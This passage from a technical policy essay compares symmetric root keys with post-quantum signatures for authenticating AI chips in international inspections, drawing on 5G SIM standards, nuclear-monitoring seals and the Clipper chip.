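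Ericsson sells network equipment with 128-bit algorithms built into the hardware, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. A draft contribution to 3GPP also describes symmetric cryptography as "not practically affected", but it notes that the French and EU cybersecurity agencies still encourage larger keys.

Even on Mitchell's assumption, an attacker would have to repeat the search for every card, unless the operator derives all its root keys from one 128-bit master key. In that case, a single search would expose every subscriber. Mitchell also noted that 3GPP standards require K to be unrecoverable from a session key, so if 2⁶⁴ quantum steps count as feasible, every SIM card with a 128-bit key violates that requirement.

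### The move to 256-bit root keys

Mitchell proposed starting with 256-bit root keys in new SIM cards. Only the card and the home operator's key store use the root key, so phones and visited networks wouldn't have to change. Old cards could keep their 128-bit keys. The card already gives the phone two 128-bit session keys, CK and IK, which together make 256 bits. The radio link would still use 128-bit encryption, but an attacker who found a key by search might be able to use it for only a few hours. Mitchell left upgrading the radio link to a later phase, probably 6G.

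The standards have largely followed this plan. Operators now have two published sets of functions that can use a 256-bit key, Tuak and the newer MILENAGE-256. Tuak is built on the hash function Keccak. ETSI's specification of MILENAGE-256 gives future quantum computers as the main reason for designing it, and presents it as a fallback in case someone finds a weakness in Keccak.

MILENAGE-256 uses Rijndael, the cipher AES is based on, with a 256-bit block size that NIST left out of the AES standard. It also accepts 128-bit keys, so an operator can install the new functions before all its systems support longer keys. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues expect 6G to use new 256-bit algorithms on the radio link too, though mainly because those algorithms perform better.

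An AI chip should have a 256-bit root key from the start, because the vendor can't lengthen it later. The key is 16 bytes longer than a 128-bit key, which adds almost nothing to the cost of the chip.

### Where 5G depends on public keys

Public keys need replacing much more urgently than symmetric keys. According to Mothukuri and Parizi, estimates of the hardware needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key have fallen from about 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to under 1 million. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. In a 2024 survey they cite, experts estimated a 34% chance that a quantum computer will be able to break today's public keys by 2034, twice the figure from two years earlier.

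A 5G phone encrypts its permanent identity with the home operator's public key, normally using elliptic-curve cryptography. An operator may use the same key for millions of subscribers, so an attacker who computed the private key could identify all of their phones, but couldn't use it to answer an authentication challenge. Mitchell didn't consider the loss of privacy catastrophic, because it would only return subscribers to the level of privacy they had in 4G, and 5G's error messages already help an attacker recognise a phone.

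The links between operators are more vulnerable to a quantum computer than K, the long-term key stored on the SIM. A home operator sends the visited network the session key over a connection protected with certificates and public-key encryption. Someone who records both that connection and the radio traffic today could later use a quantum computer to extract the session key and decrypt the subscriber's calls. A longer K doesn't help, because the attacker can get the session key without searching for K.

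eSIMs have the most serious weakness. When an eSIM downloads a profile, it uses elliptic curves to agree with the operator's server on a key that encrypts the profile. An attacker who recorded the download could later work out that key and read the root key inside the profile, however long it is. The attacker could also compute the private keys behind the certificates and make a computer pass for a genuine eSIM. A factory-made SIM card avoids this, provided that the card maker sent the operator its copy of the root key safely.

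### Replacing the public keys

In August 2024 NIST published three standards designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are signature schemes. Governments generally want high-priority systems to switch to such algorithms by about 2030 and everything else by 2035.

Mobile networks take most of their public-key methods from internet standards, so 3GPP is largely waiting for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to finish the quantum-resistant versions. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues say connection encryption is fairly easy to upgrade, because two systems can start using ML-KEM as soon as both support it. Certificates take longer, since every device that checks them needs new software and a new root key to trust.

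3GPP designed the method for concealing subscribers' identities, so it has to replace that method itself. Its draft study from February (3GPP, 2026) lists 16 candidates. Most use post-quantum encryption, sometimes combined with elliptic curves in case one of the two fails. With the middle-sized version of ML-KEM, the phone would send 1,088 bytes in place of a 32-byte elliptic-curve key.

Three of the candidates use symmetric keys. In these, the home operator must know which subscriber's key to use before it can decrypt the message that identifies the subscriber. The operator could give many phones the same key, but a thief who extracted it from one SIM card could then identify all of those phones. A chip inspection avoids this problem because serial numbers aren't secret.

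Thales and SK Telecom have already piloted 5G SIM cards that conceal identities with ML-KEM, according to *Analysis of Post-Quantum Cryptography in User Equipment in 5G and Beyond* (2025). *QORE* (2025) describes a post-quantum design for a 5G core network that includes concealed identities. GSMA has published guidelines for the transition to post-quantum cryptography, and *Post-Quantum Migration in Brownfield 5G Core Networks* (2026) cites version 2.0 of them alongside 3GPP's study.

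Binding standards will take longer. 3GPP expects to freeze Release 20, its current set of specifications, in mid-2027 and to complete Release 21 in early 2029 at the earliest. For 6G, Release 20 contains only studies, and 6GWorld's *3GPP in Fukuoka* reports that work on the 6G standard itself should start with Release 21. Nokia, which is involved in the work, says the post-quantum study should protect 6G from the start and also let 5G migrate. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues predict that 6G will have full post-quantum support from its first release and that deployment will begin in 2030, about a year after the earliest completion date for Release 21.

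### Getting vectors to the inspector without public keys

A chip inspection would have the same weak points. If the inspector downloads a batch of authentication vectors over a connection protected with elliptic-curve cryptography, a chip owner with a quantum computer could read the expected responses.

The connection also has to prove that the vectors came from the key holder. If the owner can impersonate the key holder, the owner can invent vectors, such as one with the challenge 47 and the expected response 12. A real chip would reject that challenge because its MAC is wrong, but the owner could have a laptop answer 12, and the inspector would record a success. Sending hashes of the responses wouldn't prevent this, because the owner could invent those too.

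A scheme that uses only symmetric cryptography therefore needs another shared key for each inspectorate, besides the root keys in the chips. It could work as follows:

1. An official from the inspectorate visits the key holder and collects a random 256-bit key on a memory stick or smart card. A courier could also deliver it in several shares, as GSMA recommends for SIM factories.
2. The key holder encrypts each new batch of vectors with keys derived from this key, attaches a MAC and a batch number, and sends the file over the internet.
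3. The inspectorate checks the MAC and the batch number before it decrypts the file.
4. Both sides replace the shared key with a hash of it and delete the old one, so that a later thief can't decrypt earlier batches.

Preuß Mattsson and colleagues oppose using shared keys in this way for mobile networks. Network engineers considered it before post-quantum algorithms were ready, but supplying a key to every pair of systems that need to communicate takes a great deal of work, and operators would still have to maintain their certificates. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues add that the Pentagon won't test or use commercial products that rely on shared keys in this way. Their objection is much weaker for inspections. Giving every pair of 500 operators a key would take 124,750 keys, while 30 inspectorates that deal only with one key holder would need just 30.

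The channel from the chip factory to the key holder needs even more care, because a recorded file of root keys would remain useful for as long as the chips are in service, while a recorded batch of vectors can't be used to pass checks once those checks are over or the vectors have expired. If a factory sends the file in 2027 under elliptic-curve encryption and someone decrypts it in 2037, that person can impersonate every chip in the file that is still in use. The factory should therefore deliver the file by hand or encrypt it with a shared key that was delivered by hand.

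The key holder could instead protect these connections with ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This would be easier to manage, and a software update could replace either algorithm if it failed. But if the inspector trusts ML-DSA to authenticate the vectors, the chip could use it too, and the inspection wouldn't need vectors.

### Post-quantum signatures on the chip

A chip using ML-DSA would attest as current accelerators do, but with a different signature algorithm. The inspector would need no secrets or authentication vectors, and could show the signed report to a court.

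The main visible drawback is size. The signature figures below come from Preuß Mattsson and colleagues, and the last row describes the basic chip inspection.

| Method | Public key, bytes | Chip's answer, bytes | Signatures per second on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 (elliptic curve) | 32 | 64 | 27,000 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 9,000 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 7,000 |
| FN-DSA-512 (standard still to come) | 897 | 666 | 7,000 |
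| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 3 |
| One-time vector | none, but 48 bytes per check | 16 | not applicable |

Most agencies consider ML-DSA-65 strong enough for general use, but the US National Security Agency requires ML-DSA-87 for national security systems. If 10,000 chips each signed one report a week with ML-DSA-65, the signatures would take up 33 MB a week, or 1.7 GB a year. A year's vectors take up only 25 MB, but a data centre could easily store either amount. At the verification speed Preuß Mattsson and colleagues give, one processor could check all 10,000 weekly signatures in about 0.6 seconds.

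An ML-DSA circuit would be much larger than one for AES, but still small compared with an AI chip. Even if a protected version needed a million logic gates, or about 4 million transistors, it would use only 0.005% of an H100's 80 billion. A vendor could also run ML-DSA as software on a security processor that the chip already has.

Getting the circuit right is harder. To sign a message, ML-DSA generates a candidate signature, checks whether its numbers are within certain limits, and tries again if they aren't. The number of attempts depends on the message. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that passed all the standard tests but accepted or rejected candidates before checking the last one or two numbers in each group. The fault appeared only on the fifth attempt with one kind of message, and it produced invalid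 signatures. A genuine chip with this fault would occasionally fail an inspection.

Park and colleagues found the fault by comparing the circuit with a reference program on large numbers of random messages. After correcting it, they tested more than 300,000 signatures without an error. They could correct the fault because they had built the circuit on a reprogrammable chip, but a vendor couldn't correct the same fault in finished AI chips. A circuit in an AI chip would also have to resist attackers who measure its power use, and Park and colleagues don't claim that theirs does.

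Makers of hardware security modules, including Thales and Entrust, added ML-DSA to some of their products through firmware updates in 2025, and a chip vendor could use such a module to sign its certificates. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues expect the implementation and certification of these modules to continue from 2026. The second version of Caliptra, an open-source security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed, includes a circuit for ML-DSA. This makes the algorithm easier to design into future accelerators, but doesn't help those already in data centres.

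### When a symmetric key would still help

For a new accelerator with one security block, post-quantum signatures are better than symmetric keys. The inspector can't forge them, and the vendor doesn't have to create a database of root keys that someone could steal. Symmetric keys still have three uses.

Some designs have room only for very small circuits. Petrie's off-switch needs thousands of blocks on each chip, and 10,000 blocks of 4 million transistors would fill half of an H100. Blocks that only checked signatures would be smaller, but even at a tenth of that size they would take up 5% of the chip, and Petrie allows 1%. AES blocks would fit much more easily, though protected ones might still exceed that limit.

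Symmetric keys could also protect some chips already in use. If a chip can run new firmware, the vendor could add ML-DSA as software and have the chip generate a new private key. The chip would then sign the new public key with its old elliptic-curve key, and the vendor would issue a certificate for it. The vendor has to do this before a quantum computer arrives, because anyone with one could forge the old signature.

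A vendor that missed the deadline could still recognise a chip by a symmetric key burned into it at the factory, if the vendor had kept a copy. Many vendors probably haven't, since public-key attestation doesn't require one. The chip's hardware would also have to keep the key away from altered firmware. If the chip checks firmware with an elliptic-curve signature, an attacker with a quantum computer could sign malicious firmware that gives the inspector false answers.

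Finally, symmetric keys protect against a flaw in the new algorithms. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a late-stage candidate in NIST's competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. ML-DSA uses different mathematics, which cryptographers have studied for much longer, so its security doesn't depend on SIKE's. But EU guidance recommends combining algorithms of ML-DSA's type with older ones where possible. For a chip, an elliptic-curve algorithm would be a poor choice of older algorithm, because it would give no protection if ML-DSA failed after a quantum computer had arrived.

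A chip could answer an inspection with both an ML-DSA signature and a response computed from its root key. An attacker would have to defeat both methods, so a theft from the key holder's database wouldn't be enough to pass. The vendor would have to put the root keys in the chips from the start, but the key holder could keep its copies offline and issue vectors only if someone found a flaw in ML-DSA.

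SLH-DSA could provide the same insurance without a key holder. It relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand better than the mathematics behind ML-DSA, and governments don't recommend combining it with another algorithm. It is too slow for busy servers, but a chip that signs one report a week could spend a minute on each signature. A new chip with room for both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA would therefore have little need for a symmetric key.

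## Whether a foreign regulator could rely on the key holder

Visited networks trust home operators to answer honestly, and doing so rarely harms them. A chip inspector working for one government would take a much bigger risk by relying on a key holder in another.

### Why operators can trust each other's answers

When a French traveller uses a phone in Tokyo, the Japanese operator bills the traveller's French operator, which pays a wholesale price and charges the traveller. If the French operator vouched for a phone that wasn't its customer's, it would have to pay for that phone's calls. If it sent wrong authentication answers, its own customers would lose service in Japan and complain. The two companies have a contract, and either can end it or sue.

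Suppose a treaty limits how many AI chips the United States and China may run, and Chinese inspectors visit a data centre in Texas that has declared 10,000 Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia or an American agency holds the root keys.

| | Roaming | Chinese inspectors in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses from a false success | the home operator, which has to pay the bill | the inspectors' government |
| Who would complain about a false success | the customer who gets the wrong bill | nobody, since the owner benefits |
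| What a refusal costs the key's holder | its own customer's service | possibly a diplomatic dispute |
| How the two sides settle disputes | invoices, contracts and courts | negotiation, or leaving the treaty |

A vendor's interests differ somewhat from its government's. Nvidia would like to sell to both sides, and would lose foreign customers if they caught it cheating. But it has to obey American law, and an outsider couldn't rule out a secret order to cooperate with the government. A foreign regulator can't easily pick a more neutral vendor either. O'Gara and colleagues note that the few companies that dominate the supply of AI chips are mostly in countries allied with the United States.

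### How a key holder could vouch for missing chips

Suppose the US government wants to move 2,000 of the Texas chips to a secret military site. The owner couldn't hide this alone, because a random sample of 150 would include about 30 of the missing chips. With the key holder's help it would be easy:

1. The key holder copies the root keys of the 2,000 chips, 64 kB in all, onto a small computer and gives it to the owner.
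2. The inspectors collect their vectors as usual, pick their sample, and have the owner's management software pass on the challenges.
3. The chips that are still in Texas answer for themselves, and the small computer answers for the others.
4. Every response matches, so the inspectors record 150 successes.

The inspectors wouldn't prevent this by adding a random number of their own, even though the key holder can't know it in advance. The small computer also has the root key, so it can work out the session key. In the toy example, the chip's root key is 36 and the challenge is 53, which gives a session key of 67. The inspectors pick 29 and ask the chip to multiply it by the session key. They expect 43, the last two digits of 67 × 29 = 1,943, and the small computer can give that answer as soon as it receives the 29.

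A more complicated protocol wouldn't stop the key holder and the chip's owner from forging answers together. In a purely symmetric scheme, the chip's answer depends only on its root key, the messages it receives and whatever it reports about itself. The key holder can supply the key, the owner can pass on the messages, and together they can make up the report. The secret lists for timed checks and the answers in Lamport's one-time signatures limit what a dishonest owner or inspector can do, but they don't constrain the key holder because they would also come from the root key.

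Disconnecting the servers wouldn't solve this, because the owner could put the copied keys in dummy cards. The inspectors could catch a cheap dummy by giving it a calculation that only a real accelerator can finish in time. That test needs no keys, but it doesn't identify the chip, so the owner could pass it with an undeclared accelerator.

The key holder could also make a genuine chip fail the check. If it told the inspectors to expect 15 when the correct response was 14, the chip would accept the challenge, return 14 and appear fake. The chip's owner could dispute the result, but only the key holder could recalculate the correct response. This would matter most to a country whose rival held the keys to its chips.

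### A private key that the vendor doesn't know

Public-key attestation can take this power away from the vendor, but only if the vendor never learns the private key. A vendor that generates the key and writes it into the chip could keep a copy and sign reports for the chip, just as a symmetric key holder could answer for it. The chip should therefore make its own key:

1. During manufacture, the chip collects random bits from electrical noise in its own circuits.
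2. It uses them to compute a private key and the matching public key.
3. It sends out only the public key, and the vendor signs a certificate for it.

The vendor can now confirm which public key belongs to chip 0042 but can't sign a report for that chip. If the owner moves the chip to a secret site, the vendor can't lend the owner a computer that signs reports with the chip's private key.

The vendor could still certify a false device by generating a new key pair on a laptop and signing a certificate stating that this key also belongs to chip 0042. To make this harder, the inspectorate could collect the public keys of all 10,000 chips before the first inspection and refuse later substitutes. The list would be about 20 MB with ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum signature scheme. The vendor would then have to put the false devices on the list before it knew which chips the government would want to hide.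 The false certificate would also bear the vendor's signature, so anyone who found it years later could prove who had made it, which isn't possible with a forged MAC.

The inspectors would still have to trust the chip's design. If the vendor had secretly limited the random bits to a million combinations, it could try them all and find the private key, and the public keys would still look normal.

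### Refusing vectors and watching requests

A key holder can also stop the inspections by refusing to issue vectors. It could blame a technical fault, or its government could forbid it to deal with the foreign inspectorate. If the chips used signatures instead, the inspectors could carry on, because they would already have the public keys. The vendor could announce that it had revoked some certificates, but the inspectors could decide whether to believe it.

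A foreign regulator's requests for vectors would also reveal to the key holder which chips the inspectors were interested in and roughly when they planned to visit. In the 3G procedure that Vodafone described, every request must include the subscriber's permanent number, so the home operator learns whose phone a foreign network is about to check.

Several measures would reduce these powers, but none removes the power to forge.

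**Requesting vectors for every chip** hides the sample from the key holder. To hide the place and date of the visit as well, the inspectorate would have to request vectors for every chip in the country each week, whether or not it planned to use them. For 10 million chips, this would be a manageable 480 MB a week. But a key holder that cooperates with the owner doesn't need to know the sample, since it can provide the answers for all the missing chips.

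**Depositing vectors in advance** with a neutral body would make it harder for the key holder to refuse to supply them. The key holder could hand over a year's supply in January, and the neutral body could release four weeks' worth at a time. But the expected responses depend on the approved firmware, so if the vendor updated the firmware in June, the remaining vectors would be wrong. The key holder would then have to make new ones, and could refuse. It would also still have the root keys, so it could recompute the deposited responses whenever the owner needed them.

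**Using several key holders** would help more. Each chip could store a second root key that the American key holder didn't know, and the inspectors could require correct answers for both keys. On their first visit, the inspectors could disconnect the server, plug in a laptop and write a random key of their own into the chip. From then on, the American key holder couldn't answer for that chip by itself. Splitting one root key between two bodies wouldn't be enough, because whoever generated it could have kept a complete copy.

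A second key, held by the inspectors, would show that they were dealing with the same device as before, but not that the device had been genuine in the first place. The inspectors would also have to trust that a circuit designed by the other side would not reveal their key. And with two keys, either side could make a genuine chip fail authentication.

### Simmons and the seismic stations

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, faced a similar problem at the start of the 1970s, when it was designing seismic stations to go into boreholes in the Soviet Union and detect secret nuclear tests. The Americans had to be sure that the Soviets hadn't altered the data, and the Soviets had to be able to read it to check that the stations weren't sending other secrets.

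Public-key cryptography wasn't yet available in the open literature. Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, describes the compromise that he and two colleagues found in 1972:

1. The station sends its data in readable form with a short MAC. Only the station and the Americans have the key.
2. The Americans check the MAC.
3. They then give the key to the Soviets, who recompute the MAC to make sure that it didn't contain a hidden message.
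4. The station uses a new key for the next block of data.

The monitor, which had to be able to trust the data, therefore held the keys. If the Soviets had held them, they could have forged years of quiet seismic readings. A Chinese inspectorate that relied on an American key holder would be accepting the same risk of forged data.

Simmons gives two reasons for abandoning shared keys. The first, explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985), was delay. The host had to trust the monitor until it received the key, because it could have forged the data if it had the key any earlier. Sending shorter blocks reduced the delay to about the time a signal takes to travel to a satellite and back twice, but couldn't eliminate it. With a public-key system, the Soviets, as host, could have the checking key from the start, and could even hold each message in a buffer until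 they had read it.

The second reason was that the Americans might want to convince others, such as the United Nations, that a nuclear test had taken place. Simmons writes that two parties with the same secret "can each do anything the other can do", so the Soviets could have dismissed the evidence as an American forgery. The Americans could still have relied on it to decide whether to leave the treaty.

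Switching to public keys alone didn't solve this second problem. In the first public-key design, the Americans generated and knew the station's private key, so they could still forge messages. The final design put at least three signing devices in a chain, one each for the Americans, the Soviets and an outside arbiter. Each side built its own device and kept its own private key, and everyone had all the checking keys. A forger would have needed all the private keys. If the Soviets had published theirs to disown a message, the other signatures would still have counted.

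Simmons describes the result as a system in which each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. AI chips would be harder to fit into such a system. A seismic station was a single sealed package, and its private key would have been erased if anyone tampered with it. A data centre has thousands of chips, all from one country's vendor, and a signature from a Chinese device next to an American chip would show only what data the chip had sent it.

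Later monitoring of nuclear tests followed Simmons's direction. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, also from Sandia, recommends public-key authentication for treaties with many parties. A station in the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must supply authenticated data before it can be certified, according to *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*.

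### Who has the keys to nuclear seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, use electronic seals to find out whether anyone has opened a container while inspectors were away. The two bodies often inspect the same sites, and an agreement prevents them from duplicating each other's work. *Containment and Surveillance* (Richter, 2008) explains that Euratom checks civil nuclear material in all its member states and may deal directly with the companies that run the plants, while the IAEA has to work through governments.

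The IAEA and Euratom both began using a German electronic seal called VACOSS after 1990. Its successor, EOSS, came from a German programme to support the IAEA, and Euratom took part in the development, according to Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004). The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes how EOSS works. The seal sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records every opening of the loop. It uses a stored set of keys to verify commands and encrypt the data it exchanges with its user. If someone opens or drills into the housing, the seal erases the keys. An internal battery keeps enough power in reserve for this for about ten years.

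*Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes who holds the keys to a comparable seal from Sandia. An inspectorate loads two symmetric keys into each seal, one for authentication and one for encryption, and keeps copies in its own data system. The plant operator gets neither key, because the design treats the operator as an adversary. Sandia chose symmetric keys because they use less battery power and need simpler electronics, which are easier to search for hidden features.

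But anyone who stole both keys could forge the seal's messages, so in the next version each device generated its own private key. At first the device sent its public key through the plant's network, where the operator could have replaced it. Sandia fixed this by having a signing device under the inspectorate's control certify the public key before the seal went to the plant. For these seals, the inspectorate has the same role as a chip vendor in attestation.

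| System | Who can produce a valid answer |
|---|---|
| Seismic station, 1972 | the station and the monitor |
| Seismic station with chained signatures | only all the parties together |
| Sandia's first seal | the seal and the inspectorate |
| Sandia's later seals | only the seal |
| AI chip with one-time vectors | the chip and the key holder, who may be on the owner's side; the inspector, for the vectors it has |

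Public keys also make equipment easier to share. The IAEA writes that public-key cryptography lets it use its newer surveillance cameras jointly with other inspectorates or states without extra security measures.

### The fear of a foreign back door

Chip owners have their own reasons to worry about keys held abroad. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. Every encrypted call included a block of data from which officials with both halves could recover the key to the call. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could send a false block, which kept the call encrypted but prevented officials from recovering its key. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government abandoned the scheme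 within a few years.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the American think tank CNAS, uses Clipper as its example of a badly designed hardware mechanism. It contrasts Clipper with the security module in Apple's iPhones and argues that well-designed mechanisms don't require secret monitoring or back doors.

China raised the same fear about Nvidia's H20, a less powerful accelerator designed to comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the US government agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged back-door risks. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either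 feature.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that GPUs should not have kill switches either, and cited Clipper as a warning. He distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that customers control themselves, such as the feature for finding a lost phone. That distinction has become less reassuring since Nvidia decided to make foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence, because the software, though not hidden, is no longer optional for those customers.

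The Chinese suspicion was understandable, even without evidence about the H20. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location checks could let someone deactivate smuggled chips in countries under export controls. A Chinese company that read this might reasonably wonder what else an American security block could do.

If a chip uses its root key only to answer inspection challenges, the key holder can impersonate the chip but can't read its data or switch it off. However, the owner would have to trust the vendor that the key isn't also a back door. The key holder picks each 128-bit challenge, and one value could be a secret command to shut down. The owner couldn't filter it out because it would look as random as any other challenge. If the chip used signatures instead, the inspector would pick the challenge, so the vendor would need the inspector's help to send such a command.

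Signatures carry a different risk, because they can contain hidden messages. Simmons called this the subliminal channel. In some schemes, a message has many valid signatures, and a chip that can choose among 1,024 of them can hide ten bits in its choice. Simmons showed that in two schemes of the time, the hidden message could be as long as the open one. Someone who knew the signing key could read it, but nobody else could tell it was there. Today's elliptic-curve signatures could hide about 32 bytes each in a similar way. If 10,000 chips each signed one report a week, they could leak about 17 MB a year, which is far too little for a large AI model but plenty for passwords and encryption keys.

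A private key that nobody outside the chip knows would block this version of the channel, though a chip could still leak a few bits by other means. One-time vectors prevent leaks better because each challenge has only one correct response. An owner who cares more about leaks than about forged results might therefore prefer symmetric keys, while a foreign inspector would prefer asymmetric ones.

### Where delegation would work

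The key holder's power to forge matters much less when the key holder and the inspector want the same result, as in domestic inspections. If the US Commerce Department held the root keys, its own inspectors could use vectors to check American data centres, and the main danger would be a corrupt employee. The department would be a better key holder than the vendor, which might be reluctant to expose a large customer. The department could also punish an owner on its own evidence, although a court might want evidence that is harder to forge.

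Allied regulators could work in much the same way. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. To help Malaysian officials detect this, an American key holder could have sent them vectors every week. A week's supply for 2,400 chips is only 115 kB. The chips would have stopped responding once the smuggler packed them, and if he had reconnected them in China, officials timing the responses would have seen them arrive too late. The Malaysians would have had to trust the Americans not to vouch for missing chips, but the Americans would have had no reason to do so.

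A customs check is simpler still. An officer could connect a sample of the chips in a shipment to a test bench, send each one a challenge and compare the serial numbers with the export licence. The officer could destroy any unused authentication vectors the same day. Customs offices would need equipment to power the chips, and unpacking expensive servers might annoy honest exporters, so the check would suit suspicious shipments better than routine ones.

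Signatures would still be better in all these cases if the chips can use them. There is also a risk that a system designed for friendly inspections will end up being used in unfriendly ones. An article from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, criticises the IAEA's long habit of adopting American domestic security equipment, such as the T-1 radio seal and the IAEA's metal seal, with little or no modification. Staff at US laboratories reply that they modified both seals before the IAEA adopted them. Richter partly supports each side. The metal seal, still the IAEA's most widely used in 2008, began as a seal of the US tax authority, but an American laboratory later made it harder to tamper with. A metal seal is fairly easy to improve. But if a government built a chip scheme for its own inspectors and later offered it for a treaty, the other side would also have to accept that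 government's key holder or wait for new chips.
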